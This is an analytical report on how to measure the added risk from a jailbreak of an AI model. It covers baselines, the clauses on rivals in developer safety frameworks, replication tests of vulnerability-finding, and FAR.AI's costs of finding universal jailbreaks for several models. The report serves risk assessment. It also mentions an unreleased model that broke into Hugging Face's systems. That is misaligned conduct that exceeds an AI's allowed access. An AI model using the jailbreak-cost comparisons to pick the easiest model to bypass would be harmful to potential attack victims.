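Attackers do jailbreak rival models, so a comparison that leaves out jailbroken rivals understates what attackers can already do. But a jailbreak takes skill to find, may stop working when the rival company patches it, and may get the user's account closed. If jailbroken rivals count, two companies could also each dismiss a jailbreak of their own model by pointing to the other's, and neither would have to fix anything.

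An open-weight model is the most dependable AI model to include in a baseline because nobody can recall its copies. But a large one takes computing power and some expertise to run, so the attackers in question may be unable to use its abilities.

Comparing the model with the tools available on a fixed past date gives reviewers a baseline that doesn't change. They can put findings from different years on the same scale, and a careless rival can't change the result by releasing something dangerous. But the older the date, the less the baseline reflects what attackers can use today. For example, almost any competent language model looks like a large addition to the tools of 2021.

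### Different attackers have different baselines

Real attackers can choose anything on the list except the past, and they won't all choose the same thing. Suppose that 20 of the 100 attackers in the example know how to jailbreak the rival model, 40 would use it as sold, and 40 are beginners who would use only ordinary tools. Without the new jailbreak, the 20 skilled attackers find 12 flaws, the 40 using the rival as sold find 22, and the beginners find 4, for a total of 38. If everyone then gets the new jailbreak, the total rises to 60 and the marginal risk is $220,000, over four times the figure from comparing only with the rival as sold.

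If the beginners can't make the new jailbreak work, they still find 4 flaws, the others find 36, and the marginal risk drops to $20,000. The baseline therefore depends heavily on the first of the six steps, naming the attacker, because an attacker who can use a difficult jailbreak can probably use a difficult alternative too.

These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get. A reviewer who can't estimate how many attackers fall into each group can still report a range and state the baseline used for each end.

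### The baselines in the Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic compared the June finding with what rival models do without a jailbreak, which is a stronger defence than saying that people could get the same result by jailbreaking those models. The security experts' open letter used three baselines: a rival's model, Anthropic's other models and an open-weight model.

Sacks compared the bypassed Fable 5 with a Fable 5 whose barrier held. The anonymous official who mentioned the Mythos bar compared it with rival models, but by what each could do at its best, whereas Anthropic compared one set of outputs.

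Anthropic and the officials disagreed mainly about the expected harm *with* the jailbreak, from which the formula subtracts the baseline. Underestimating what the jailbreak unlocked makes the result too low, even if the baseline is right.

### OpenAI's framework and its clause on rivals

The large developers have published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. These rules apply to whole models and to catastrophic harm, not to single jailbreaks, but a company rating a jailbreak of its model can hardly ignore the baseline in its own safety policy.

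OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses more than one baseline. To decide which dangers to track, OpenAI considers whether a harmful outcome would be "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost with tools such as those "available as of 2021" but without frontier AI. For biological and chemical weapons, it sets the first threshold, called High, at meaningful help to novices "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". This baseline is fixed at a past date, and it generously assumes that the novice has unlimited use of the tools available then.

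OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity has no baseline date for comparison. A model reaches the threshold by removing "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI does not say whether a bottleneck still counts as "existing" if a rival's model has already removed it.

Rivals come in when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Its safety advisers consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and on public evidence of how well those companies protect them. A further clause covers a rival that releases a model with High or Critical capability (Critical is the level above High) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reasoning is that such a release could raise the risk in the world so much that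 its own safeguards achieve less. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires, on three conditions:

- It must assess that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

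Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. The clause does set a real limit, since it doesn't let OpenAI be as careless as the least careful company. But OpenAI makes the assessment itself, and the comparison covers only one domain at a time.

If applied to jailbreaks, the clause would give little support to the argument that one counts for less because a rival's model can be jailbroken too. The clause covers rivals that release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. One successful bypass doesn't show that a rival lacks such safeguards, just as the Amazon finding didn't show that Fable 5 had none. An open-weight model with High capability would fit the clause much more clearly.

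OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law, puts cyber help "equivalent to publicly available resources" in the lowest of three tiers. That tier can also include material help with live operations that use known methods of attack, so even there OpenAI accepts that a model can add something when the methods are already known. For biological and chemical threats, the document repeats the 2021 baseline.

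These rules may not last. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then it suspected that a forthcoming model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still applied the framework to Astra and linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said the company was working on a framework to codify new practices for training models safely. Neither announcement makes clear what will happen to the clause on rivals.

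### The other developers' baselines

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the approaches of its members Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table gives the positions of the other five as the Forum described them in June 2025.

| Company | What it compared a model with in June 2025 | Operative words |
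|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline when first assessing danger; rivals' conduct when reconsidering safeguards | "more conservative safeguards than the other AI developer" |
| Google | Other widely available models with no demonstrated part in severe risks | "meaningfully different from other widely available models" |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | "net new" |
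| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information, including open-weight models | "the marginal capability uplift" |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" |

The Anthropic entry describes the company's position before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic then measured a model's dangers before any safeguards, against a 2023 baseline, and could reconsider its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In that case it promised to stay more conservative than the other developer and to push for regulation. OpenAI's clause has much the same structure.

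That earlier policy would have separated two issues that the Fable 5 dispute combined. A 2023 baseline excludes GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's abilities wouldn't make Fable 5's look smaller. They could only affect how much protection Anthropic should apply. The June 2026 defence instead judged the finding itself against rival models available at the time. It is consistent to use one baseline for a model's catastrophic potential and another for a minor jailbreak, but the second is far more lenient.

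Google's rule stands out because it lets a similar model elsewhere support a lower level of security only if that model hasn't demonstrably contributed to severe risks. This gives some protection against a reckless release becoming the standard for others. The condition helps less when the other model is only a few weeks old, since such a short clean record is weak evidence.

The Forum does not specify in these summaries whether to compare against a rival's model as customers normally find it or after a jailbreak. In the invented example, that choice alone determines whether there is a small marginal risk or none.

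### The Forum's unsettled question

The Frontier Model Forum describes two approaches. A company can fix its standard at some date, or it can keep reassessing what its model adds to everything already available. The Forum sees the fixed standard as clear and consistent, but thinks companies would struggle to keep to it while competitors with weaker safeguards moved ahead. A fixed standard also ignores changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI.

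A moving baseline keeps up with such changes, but it can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and the total grows large. An irresponsible company can also shift the baseline for everyone else by releasing a risky model.

The Forum called the choice between the two an open question. It mentioned one possible arrangement, in which developers commit to standards at least as strict as the prevailing ones and share enough about their safeguards for others to make the comparison. This would solve part of the problem the Fable 5 reviewers faced, since a company usually can't see its rivals' safeguards, but it would not stop the prevailing standard from falling. The Forum's members also have a commercial interest in the answer, because a strict fixed baseline would restrict their own products.

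The Frontier Model Forum returned to the subject in February 2026 with *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, which recommends testing whether a model can do certain things "significantly better than other available baseline resources". These include planning an attack, finding and exploiting a flaw unknown to the software's maker, writing complex malware, and carrying out an attack without human help. The paper also suggests comparing new models with a reference model, but does not choose one. It does not define the baseline resources either, so two evaluators could both follow the advice and use different comparisons.

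The word "significantly" is also open to interpretation. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that its members describe the help that matters as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that companies have to use their own judgement about how much that is. In the invented example, someone has to decide that $150,000 is moderate. Companies that share a baseline could therefore still reach different verdicts.

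Among the members' main cyber thresholds, Amazon's is the most explicit about its baseline. To meet the threshold, a model must give a moderately skilled attacker material help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", enough to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The work that Moussouris describes would fall well short of that, since the flaws were already known or the researchers had planted them. But Amazon wrote the threshold to test the full capabilities of its own models. Its researchers could reasonably have reported a bypass of Fable 5 that fell far below it if they thought the same technique might unlock more dangerous help.

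The Frontier Model Forum found that most thresholds concern low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. A beginner's alternative to the model may be a search engine or a free chatbot. A state's hackers already have expert staff and their own tools, so a model has to do much more to add to their abilities. The US government gave the risk of use by foreign military intelligence as its reason for the Fable 5 controls. Comparing the model with what a beginner can do would greatly overstate the marginal risk from those users.

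The Forum also leaves open how to treat small gains spread across many novices. Together, these novices could upset the balance between attackers and defenders, even if none of them gains enough to cross a threshold. The formula can cover this case because it adds up the harm from everyone who attacks. To use it that way, a reviewer needs to estimate how many people will use the jailbreak and test how much it helps each of them.

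## Testing whether other models give the same result

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 depends on an experiment in which the company tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. It reported that they could. Such an experiment involves many small choices, and a careless or motivated tester can make them in ways that determine the result before any model is given the code.

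### What makes a comparison fair

Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether another model can find the same flaw that a jailbroken model found in a program. Both models need the same code, instructions and tools, because a model that can run the program and see it crash will usually do better than one that can only read the code. Neither model should learn where the flaw is. A reviewer who knows can easily give it away by sending only the page of code that contains the flaw, or by asking about the right type of mistake.

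The reviewer also has to decide beforehand what will count as the same result. A model may point to the right line and give the wrong reason, or list the right flaw ninth after eight imaginary ones. If a model refuses, the reviewer should record a refusal and not a failure, because a refusal shows nothing about what the model is able to do. (Whether to jailbreak the rival and try again is part of choosing the baseline.)

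One run proves as little here as it does when reproducing a jailbreak. If a model finds a flaw in a fraction *p* of its runs, its chance of finding it at least once in *n* runs is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten runs. This helps an attacker, who can keep trying. It also means that "the model could find the flaw" is not very informative without the number of tries. The number of tries matters for failures too. A model that fails three times out of three could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After eight failures out of eight, the upper limit is still 31%.

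The same number of runs can cost very different amounts on different models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28. An attacker could make about 44 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. A reviewer who allows each model one attempt will therefore understate what a patient attacker can do with the cheaper model.

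Extra attempts also produce more reports of flaws that don't exist, and someone has to sort through them. Suppose two models each find the same four real flaws in a program, but the first produces 5 reports and the second produces 200. They would score the same if only real flaws were counted, but if an expert needs 15 minutes to check each report, the first model's reports take 1.25 hours to check and the second's take 50.

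An attacker may need only one real flaw. Even so, someone who checks the reports in random order should expect to spend about 18 minutes on the first list before reaching one, and about ten hours on the second.

The simplest way to measure false alarms is to include some code with no flaws, ideally the same program after its developers have fixed it. Without that control, a model that labels every program unsafe gets a perfect score.

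### Anthropic's replication

When Anthropic first made the comparison on 12 June, it named only GPT-5.5. On 30 June it reported that "many less capable models" could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. It also reported that every model it tested could produce the one piece of code that demonstrated an exploit. The eight models it named were its own Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8; OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; and Kimi K2.7.

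If the results are right, they are strong evidence about the exploit code. Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model, and an attacker seems to gain little by getting the same code from Fable 5. Amazon and the Commerce Department also had the report and could have caught a false claim, but neither is known to have disputed this one.

Anthropic published only a couple of sentences of results. It did not give the prompts, the tools or the number of runs, so "could identify" might describe a model that succeeds every time or one that succeeded once in fifty. It also did not report the number of false alarms. The biggest gap may be that it did not say whether the models had to search whole programs or received only the flawed part.

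It is unclear why Anthropic named eight models for the exploit and three for the flaws. The other five may have missed some of the flaws, Anthropic may not have tried them, or the three may be examples. The later post also does not repeat the 12 June claim that the other models needed no bypass. This omission matters more for the exploit code than for the flaws, because models are more likely to refuse to write exploits.

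Even with fuller reporting, a test that every model passes can't rank the models. Eight passes out of eight suggest that this demonstration was easy to write, but they don't show whether Fable 5, with the same bypass, would have beaten the others on harder code.

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have filled these gaps. Moussouris's account for Luta Security describes what Amazon's researchers did and mentions no rerun of her own. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, but Anthropic cites it only on the safeguards' strength. News coverage such as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* repeated Anthropic's results without checking them. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most but admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

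Outsiders can't repeat the test properly while the Amazon paper and its code stay private. Amazon could probably release the code with the planted flaws safely, because the researchers prepared it for the test and those flaws exist nowhere else. Anyone could then run the comparison without knowing how the bypass works.

### Confirming a flaw is easier than finding it

Others have publicly run comparisons of this kind, using flaws that Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, had found. Anthropic showcased several old flaws when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. One had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years, and another had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years.

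The best-known test came from AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and patches software flaws. Stanislav Fort, its founder and chief scientist, described the test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave eight small or cheap models only the function (a self-contained piece of a program) that contained the FreeBSD flaw, explained what the function was for, and asked them to assess its security. Each model answered in a single response, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (words or parts of words).

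The models' results on the OpenBSD flaw differed sharply. Fort gave OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b an A+ for working out the whole problem. Qwen3 32B, which had got the FreeBSD flaw right, classified the code as secure and received an F.

Fort concluded that the ability to discover flaws is already widely available, and that the system around a model matters more than the model. This conclusion suits his company, AISLE, whose business is a system of this kind that works with models from any developer. But he published the full transcripts, so others can check his grades.

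Critics objected that Fort had shown the models where to look. A large codebase can have hundreds of thousands of files, and a model searching it has to select which ones to examine, with no guarantee that there is anything to find. Fort acknowledged that some of his prompts contained hints, and called the results an upper bound on what the models would manage in a fully autonomous search. He replied that a well-designed system narrows the search before it prompts a model.

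This narrowing can hide a model's false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, and a model always recognises a flawed function but also wrongly flags one sound function in twenty. The model is right every time if a tester shows it only the flawed function, but if it checks the whole program, it reports about 500 false alarms along with the real flaw.

Fort's own test had this problem. Soon after Fort published it, Chase Brower pointed out on X that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then tested a set of models on both versions of the function. The six models with complete results each found the flaw in the unrepaired code in all three runs, but they gave the right answer on the repaired code in just 6 of 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right about the repaired code every time, and three models were wrong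 every time.

Those three models had described the original flaw quite accurately, so their success wasn't pure luck. But they would have flagged the function whether or not it had a flaw, so anyone using them to search a whole operating system would need a second check.

### The same models in different set-ups

Two other security companies tried leading public models of the time on the same flaws. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) ran five models eight times each, first on the whole file that contained the flaw and then on the flawed function alone. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* covers five pieces of software, two of which Semgrep also tested. Vidoc gave a model the file and had it plan how to divide the work. Separate copies of the model then examined one part each, and could look at other files to check suspected flaws.

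| Flaw and model | Semgrep, whole file | Semgrep, flawed function only | Vidoc Security, file divided by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 3 |

The Semgrep columns count runs in which the model made the right flaw its main finding and explained a good part of how it worked. For OpenBSD, that means at least two of the three components Semgrep looked for. Only one of those 64 runs earned full marks. A looser standard would change the first column a lot, because Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven of eight runs on the FreeBSD file, but only after naming a different problem.

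Each row covers one model and one flaw. Opus 4.6 goes from never succeeding to always succeeding, depending on how much code it sees at once and how the tester organises the search. A company could cite the last column to show that public models match Mythos Preview, or the first to show that they don't. Anthropic's one-line summary of its replication would be compatible with any of the three set-ups.

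Vidoc Security's design avoids part of the objection to Fort's, because the model divided up the file itself and nobody told it which part mattered. But Vidoc still chose the file, and it didn't publish the number of false reports. The model split the FreeBSD file into 42 parts, only one of which held the target flaw, so the output from the other 41 would show whether the method is usable in practice.

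Its other cases show why a tester should define success in advance. Both models found the flaw in the Botan encryption library in all three runs, but neither fully reproduced the flaws in FFmpeg, a video program, or wolfSSL, another encryption library. In the closest wolfSSL run, the model noticed a missing check in the right place but misunderstood what it was supposed to prevent. Vidoc counted this as partial, though a less scrupulous tester could have called it a match.

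Both companies sell security software, and like Fort they reached conclusions that favour what they sell. Vidoc Security sells the workflow around the model, and argues that this workflow is the hard part. Semgrep makes code scanners, and reports that it works better to pick out suspicious code with conventional analysis first than to give a model the whole file. These claims may all be true, and they partly agree with each other, but no neutral body has run this comparison.

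A comparison can also be unfair to the stronger model. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos came 15th out of 17 configurations at finding the known examples of one type of web flaw. Semgrep used an AI judge to score Mythos and a fixed matching rule to score the others. It also ran Mythos inside a product that looks for many types of flaw at once. Semgrep disclosed both differences, and either could partly explain the poor ranking.

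After Anthropic had finished scanning FreeBSD, AISLE ran its own system on the same code and found three more vulnerabilities, which it says FreeBSD's security team confirmed. Fort later presented this in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* as proof that the work doesn't require Mythos. It supports his view better than the eight-model test did, because the flaws were unknown and so nobody could have given the system hints about them. But it is evidence about AISLE's complete system, which an attacker doesn't get by downloading a cheap model.

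### Fewer false alarms as an advantage

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch concluded that the model was clearly far ahead at building exploits. It was less sure about the model's lead in finding flaws, because Anthropic had put up to $100 million in usage credits into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. Epoch thought Mythos probably did better at finding flaws mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

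A model that can build an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real, and so discard many false findings before anyone has to read them.

The evidence is mixed. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one real, low-severity flaw and reported four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. The results across 281 open-source projects look much better. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside firms reviewed 1,900 of the model's 23,019 candidate flaws and confirmed 90.8% of them. Nobody outside Anthropic had checked the other 21,119. Checking them at 15 minutes each would take about 5,300 hours, and a serious flaw in unfamiliar code can easily take more than 15 minutes to check.

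The usual comparison is whether GPT-5.5 "could identify" the flaws that Fable 5 identified. If Epoch is right, this tests the ability that the two models are most likely to share. To find out whether the jailbreak saved an attacker any work, Anthropic would also need to compare how many wrong reports each model produced.

### From one flaw to a whole attack

An attacker who has found a flaw still has to exploit it, move through the victim's network and reach something valuable. Two models that look the same on one step can differ widely over the whole sequence. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and one model succeeds at each step 99% of the time and the other 95% of the time. If a tester tries a single step eight times, the weaker model has about a two in three chance of a perfect score. Over all 32 steps, the stronger model completes 72% of its attacks and the weaker one 19%. (Real steps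 aren't independent, and a model can often retry one that failed, so the true gap may be smaller or larger.)

In July 2026, AISI compared open-weight models with major developers' closed models, using 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Each model got five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

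AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network of roughly 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran most models ten times with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro had matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but on the range it did worse than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for cyber work.

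AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months comes from these two sets of results, with the larger gap on the longer attacks. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The ranges are also easier to attack than a well-protected company because nobody defends them. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may slightly underrate them.

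The estimate doesn't apply to Mythos. GLM-5.2 matched models from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI describes as two of the largest jumps it has seen. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps as quickly. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, the successor to the Kimi model in Anthropic's replication. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder, and its safeguards did nothing to stop it from developing exploits.

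GPT-5.5 is a closer match to Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. But Epoch AI notes that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. An earlier version had been very close to GPT-5.5, so some of the public disagreement about whether the two models were equal came from people comparing GPT-5.5 with different versions of Mythos Preview.

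Opus 4.8 is the most useful example for the Fable 5 dispute, because Anthropic says Opus 4.8 found the same flaws in the Amazon material. Irregular, a security testing company, has a benchmark that requires a model to complete an attack scenario from start to finish. According to figures that Epoch took from Anthropic's launch post, Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of its runs, and Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, completed 36.7%. So two models can find the same flaws in Amazon's material even though one completes a whole attack more than twice as often in testing.

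In Anthropic's own *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they worried most about the later steps, in which Mythos Preview could turn flaws into usable components and combine them into complete attacks.

Whether this counts against Fable 5 depends on what the bypass unlocked. If it unlocked only flaw-finding and simple test code, an attacker would have needed another model or their own skill for the remaining steps, so the comparison should cover only flaw-finding. If it also worked for the later steps, the comparison should cover a whole attack. A reviewer could find out by running the bypassed Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 on the same cyber range. If the bypassed model got stuck where GPT-5.5 did, and Mythos 5 got further, Anthropic would have much better evidence that its safeguards had still blocked the important capabilities that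 GPT-5.5 lacks.

### Comparing people with and without the model

All of these tests compare models with each other, but uplift concerns what a person can do with a model's help. Scientists can measure that directly with a randomised trial. Hong and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. A randomly chosen half could use AI models as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet. Because the split was random, any large difference between the groups would probably be due to the AI.

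The researchers found no significant difference on their main measure, completion of the core sequence of tasks. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed it, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few finishers, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on this measure. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have moderately reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result can't be carried over to those of 2026.

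The same design would work for a jailbreak. One group would use ordinary tools, a second a rival model, and a third the jailbroken model. The difference between the second and third groups would show what the jailbreak adds for people who already have the rival model. The results would also reflect false alarms, because participants would lose time on them.

A trial needs nearly 400 participants in each group to tell a 50% success rate from a 60% one by the usual statistical standards. No developer could organise that in the days after a jailbreak report. But a developer could run the trial before launch, with the safeguards switched off, and would then already have an estimate of the most that a jailbreak could add.

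## How far equal results elsewhere lower the risk

Even if a fair test shows that GPT-5.5 finds the same flaws as a jailbroken Fable 5, with no more false alarms, a reviewer still has to decide how much that reduces the danger. Attackers also care about price, effort and the chance of getting caught, and a developer has to think about the next bypass as well as this one.

### The substitution argument

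An attacker who wants a job done will use the cheapest model that can do it, and will try another if the first one refuses. A new bypass therefore adds harm only if it costs less than what the attacker would have used anyway:

*saving to the attacker = max(0, A − B)*

*A* is the total effort, money and risk of detection involved in using the least demanding alternative that can do the job, and *B* is the same total for the new bypass. Both include finding a way past the safeguards and running the model. The saving can't fall below zero, because an attacker can ignore a bypass whose total is higher than the alternative's.

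A saving causes harm mainly by letting in people who couldn't afford to attack before. When *B* is lower than *A*:

*added harm = (attackers who can pay B − attackers who can pay A) × average damage per attack*

People who could pay *A* would have attacked anyway. They might spend the money they save on more attacks, so this slightly understates the harm.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated part of these costs for four leading models. The report comes from FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI safeguards. The researchers collected 67 components of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and used software to combine them at random into 1,000 candidates. An experienced tester chose another 500 combinations by hand. The team counted a candidate as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful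 requests in any one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
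| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 for $500. An attacker who wants something that Grok 4.5 does equally well can already get it for $58, so the new jailbreak saves them no money. If the makers of Grok and Gemini then repaired their models, and attackers had only these four models to choose from, the cheapest alternative would cost over $14,200. The Fable 5 jailbreak would then save an attacker at least $13,700.

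To estimate the harm, suppose that 900 would-be attackers can pay $58, 600 can pay $500 and 50 can pay $14,200. While Grok is easy to jailbreak, 900 people attack whether or not the Fable 5 jailbreak exists. After the repairs, at most 50 people attack without the Fable 5 jailbreak and 600 attack with it. If each attack does $10,000 of damage, the jailbreak adds at least $5.5 million of damage.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, describes the prices as a measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find with FAR.AI's own tools, not as market prices. Once somebody has posted a jailbreak online, the next user can find it for almost nothing, whichever model it works on.

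The lowest and highest figures also come from different calculations. The $58 is the average amount spent per jailbreak found, while the $14,200 is a statistical lower limit based on a simulated attacker who tests candidates one at a time. When Timm and colleagues applied the second method to cyber requests alone, they got $206 for Grok 4.5 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By that measure, the gap between Grok and the two strongest models is still large, at about 70-fold instead of 245-fold.

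Random search found no universal biology jailbreak in any of the four models. A developer therefore couldn't excuse a biology jailbreak of Fable 5 by pointing to the $58 cost of jailbreaking Grok, because Grok's cheap jailbreaks were in the other four fields.

The researchers also didn't test how accurate or useful the jailbroken answers were. A cheap jailbreak of Grok is an alternative only for tasks that Grok does well enough.

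The table may leave out the easiest alternative, a jailbroken copy of the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Timm and colleagues used this copy to write most of their harmful requests, then collected its answers and built their marking scheme from them. An attacker who could run that model would already have had some version of the same material, though nobody has established how good it was.

### When no other model can do the job

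A model that succeeds less often is still an alternative, but each success costs more. The cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. In Irregular's attack scenarios, Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of its runs and Mythos 5 completed 36.7%. If every run cost $100, a success would cost about $602 with Opus 4.8 and $272 with Mythos 5. If free bypasses gave an attacker the full abilities of both models, using Mythos 5 instead of Opus 4.8 would save about $330 per successful attack.

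If no other model ever succeeds at a task, the attacker has to hire people or give up. AISI published an example of a jump in ability in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168.

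AISI had switched off the safeguards for this test. Suppose an attacker could find a bypass with the same effect for $1,000, and would otherwise have to pay specialists $50,000. The bypass would save nearly $49,000 on the first attack. A $1,000 bypass that unlocked only what Grok 4.5 already does for $58 would save nothing, even if it used the same technique.

The test doesn't show that Astra is unique, because it compared only OpenAI's own models. The network also had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. But the result shows how quickly another model can stop being a usable alternative, since even a free copy of GPT-5.6 Sol with no safeguards would have been useless for this job.

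### Whether a small bypass points to a larger one

GPT-5.5 has matched only what the bypass has produced so far, so its equal results don't resolve the officials' worry about what else might get through the same gap.

The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often small bypasses turn up in models that also have large ones:

*new odds of a large bypass = old odds × (chance of the small bypass if a large one exists ÷ chance of it if none exists)*

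Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a capable team could find a large bypass of the model within a month. If a small bypass is five times as likely in a model with such a weakness as in one without it, finding a small bypass raises the odds to 5 to 4, or a 56% chance. If a small bypass is equally likely either way, the estimate stays at 20%.

Anthropic can argue that the Amazon finding is close to the second case. Some requests inside the safety margin will get through even if the dangerous ones are well protected. A technique that hid the nature of a request from the classifiers would be much more worrying, since it would probably work on more dangerous requests too. A reviewer who has the technique can test it on harder tasks, which is much better than guessing from the small bypass.

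FAR.AI's results partly support the officials. In Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, random attacks and expert attacks nearly always did best in the same fields. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Timm and colleagues concluded that the expert had improved attacks on the same weak points. So a crude attack that partly works can show where a better one will succeed, at least in these two poorly protected models.

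### What a failed search proves

Anthropic's reassurance was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. How much that proves depends on the number and kind of attempts. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.)

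The 0.3% limit covers only attempts of the same kind. FAR.AI drew its 1,000 candidates from more than 100 million possible combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so even a fair sample with no successes can't rule out hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks.

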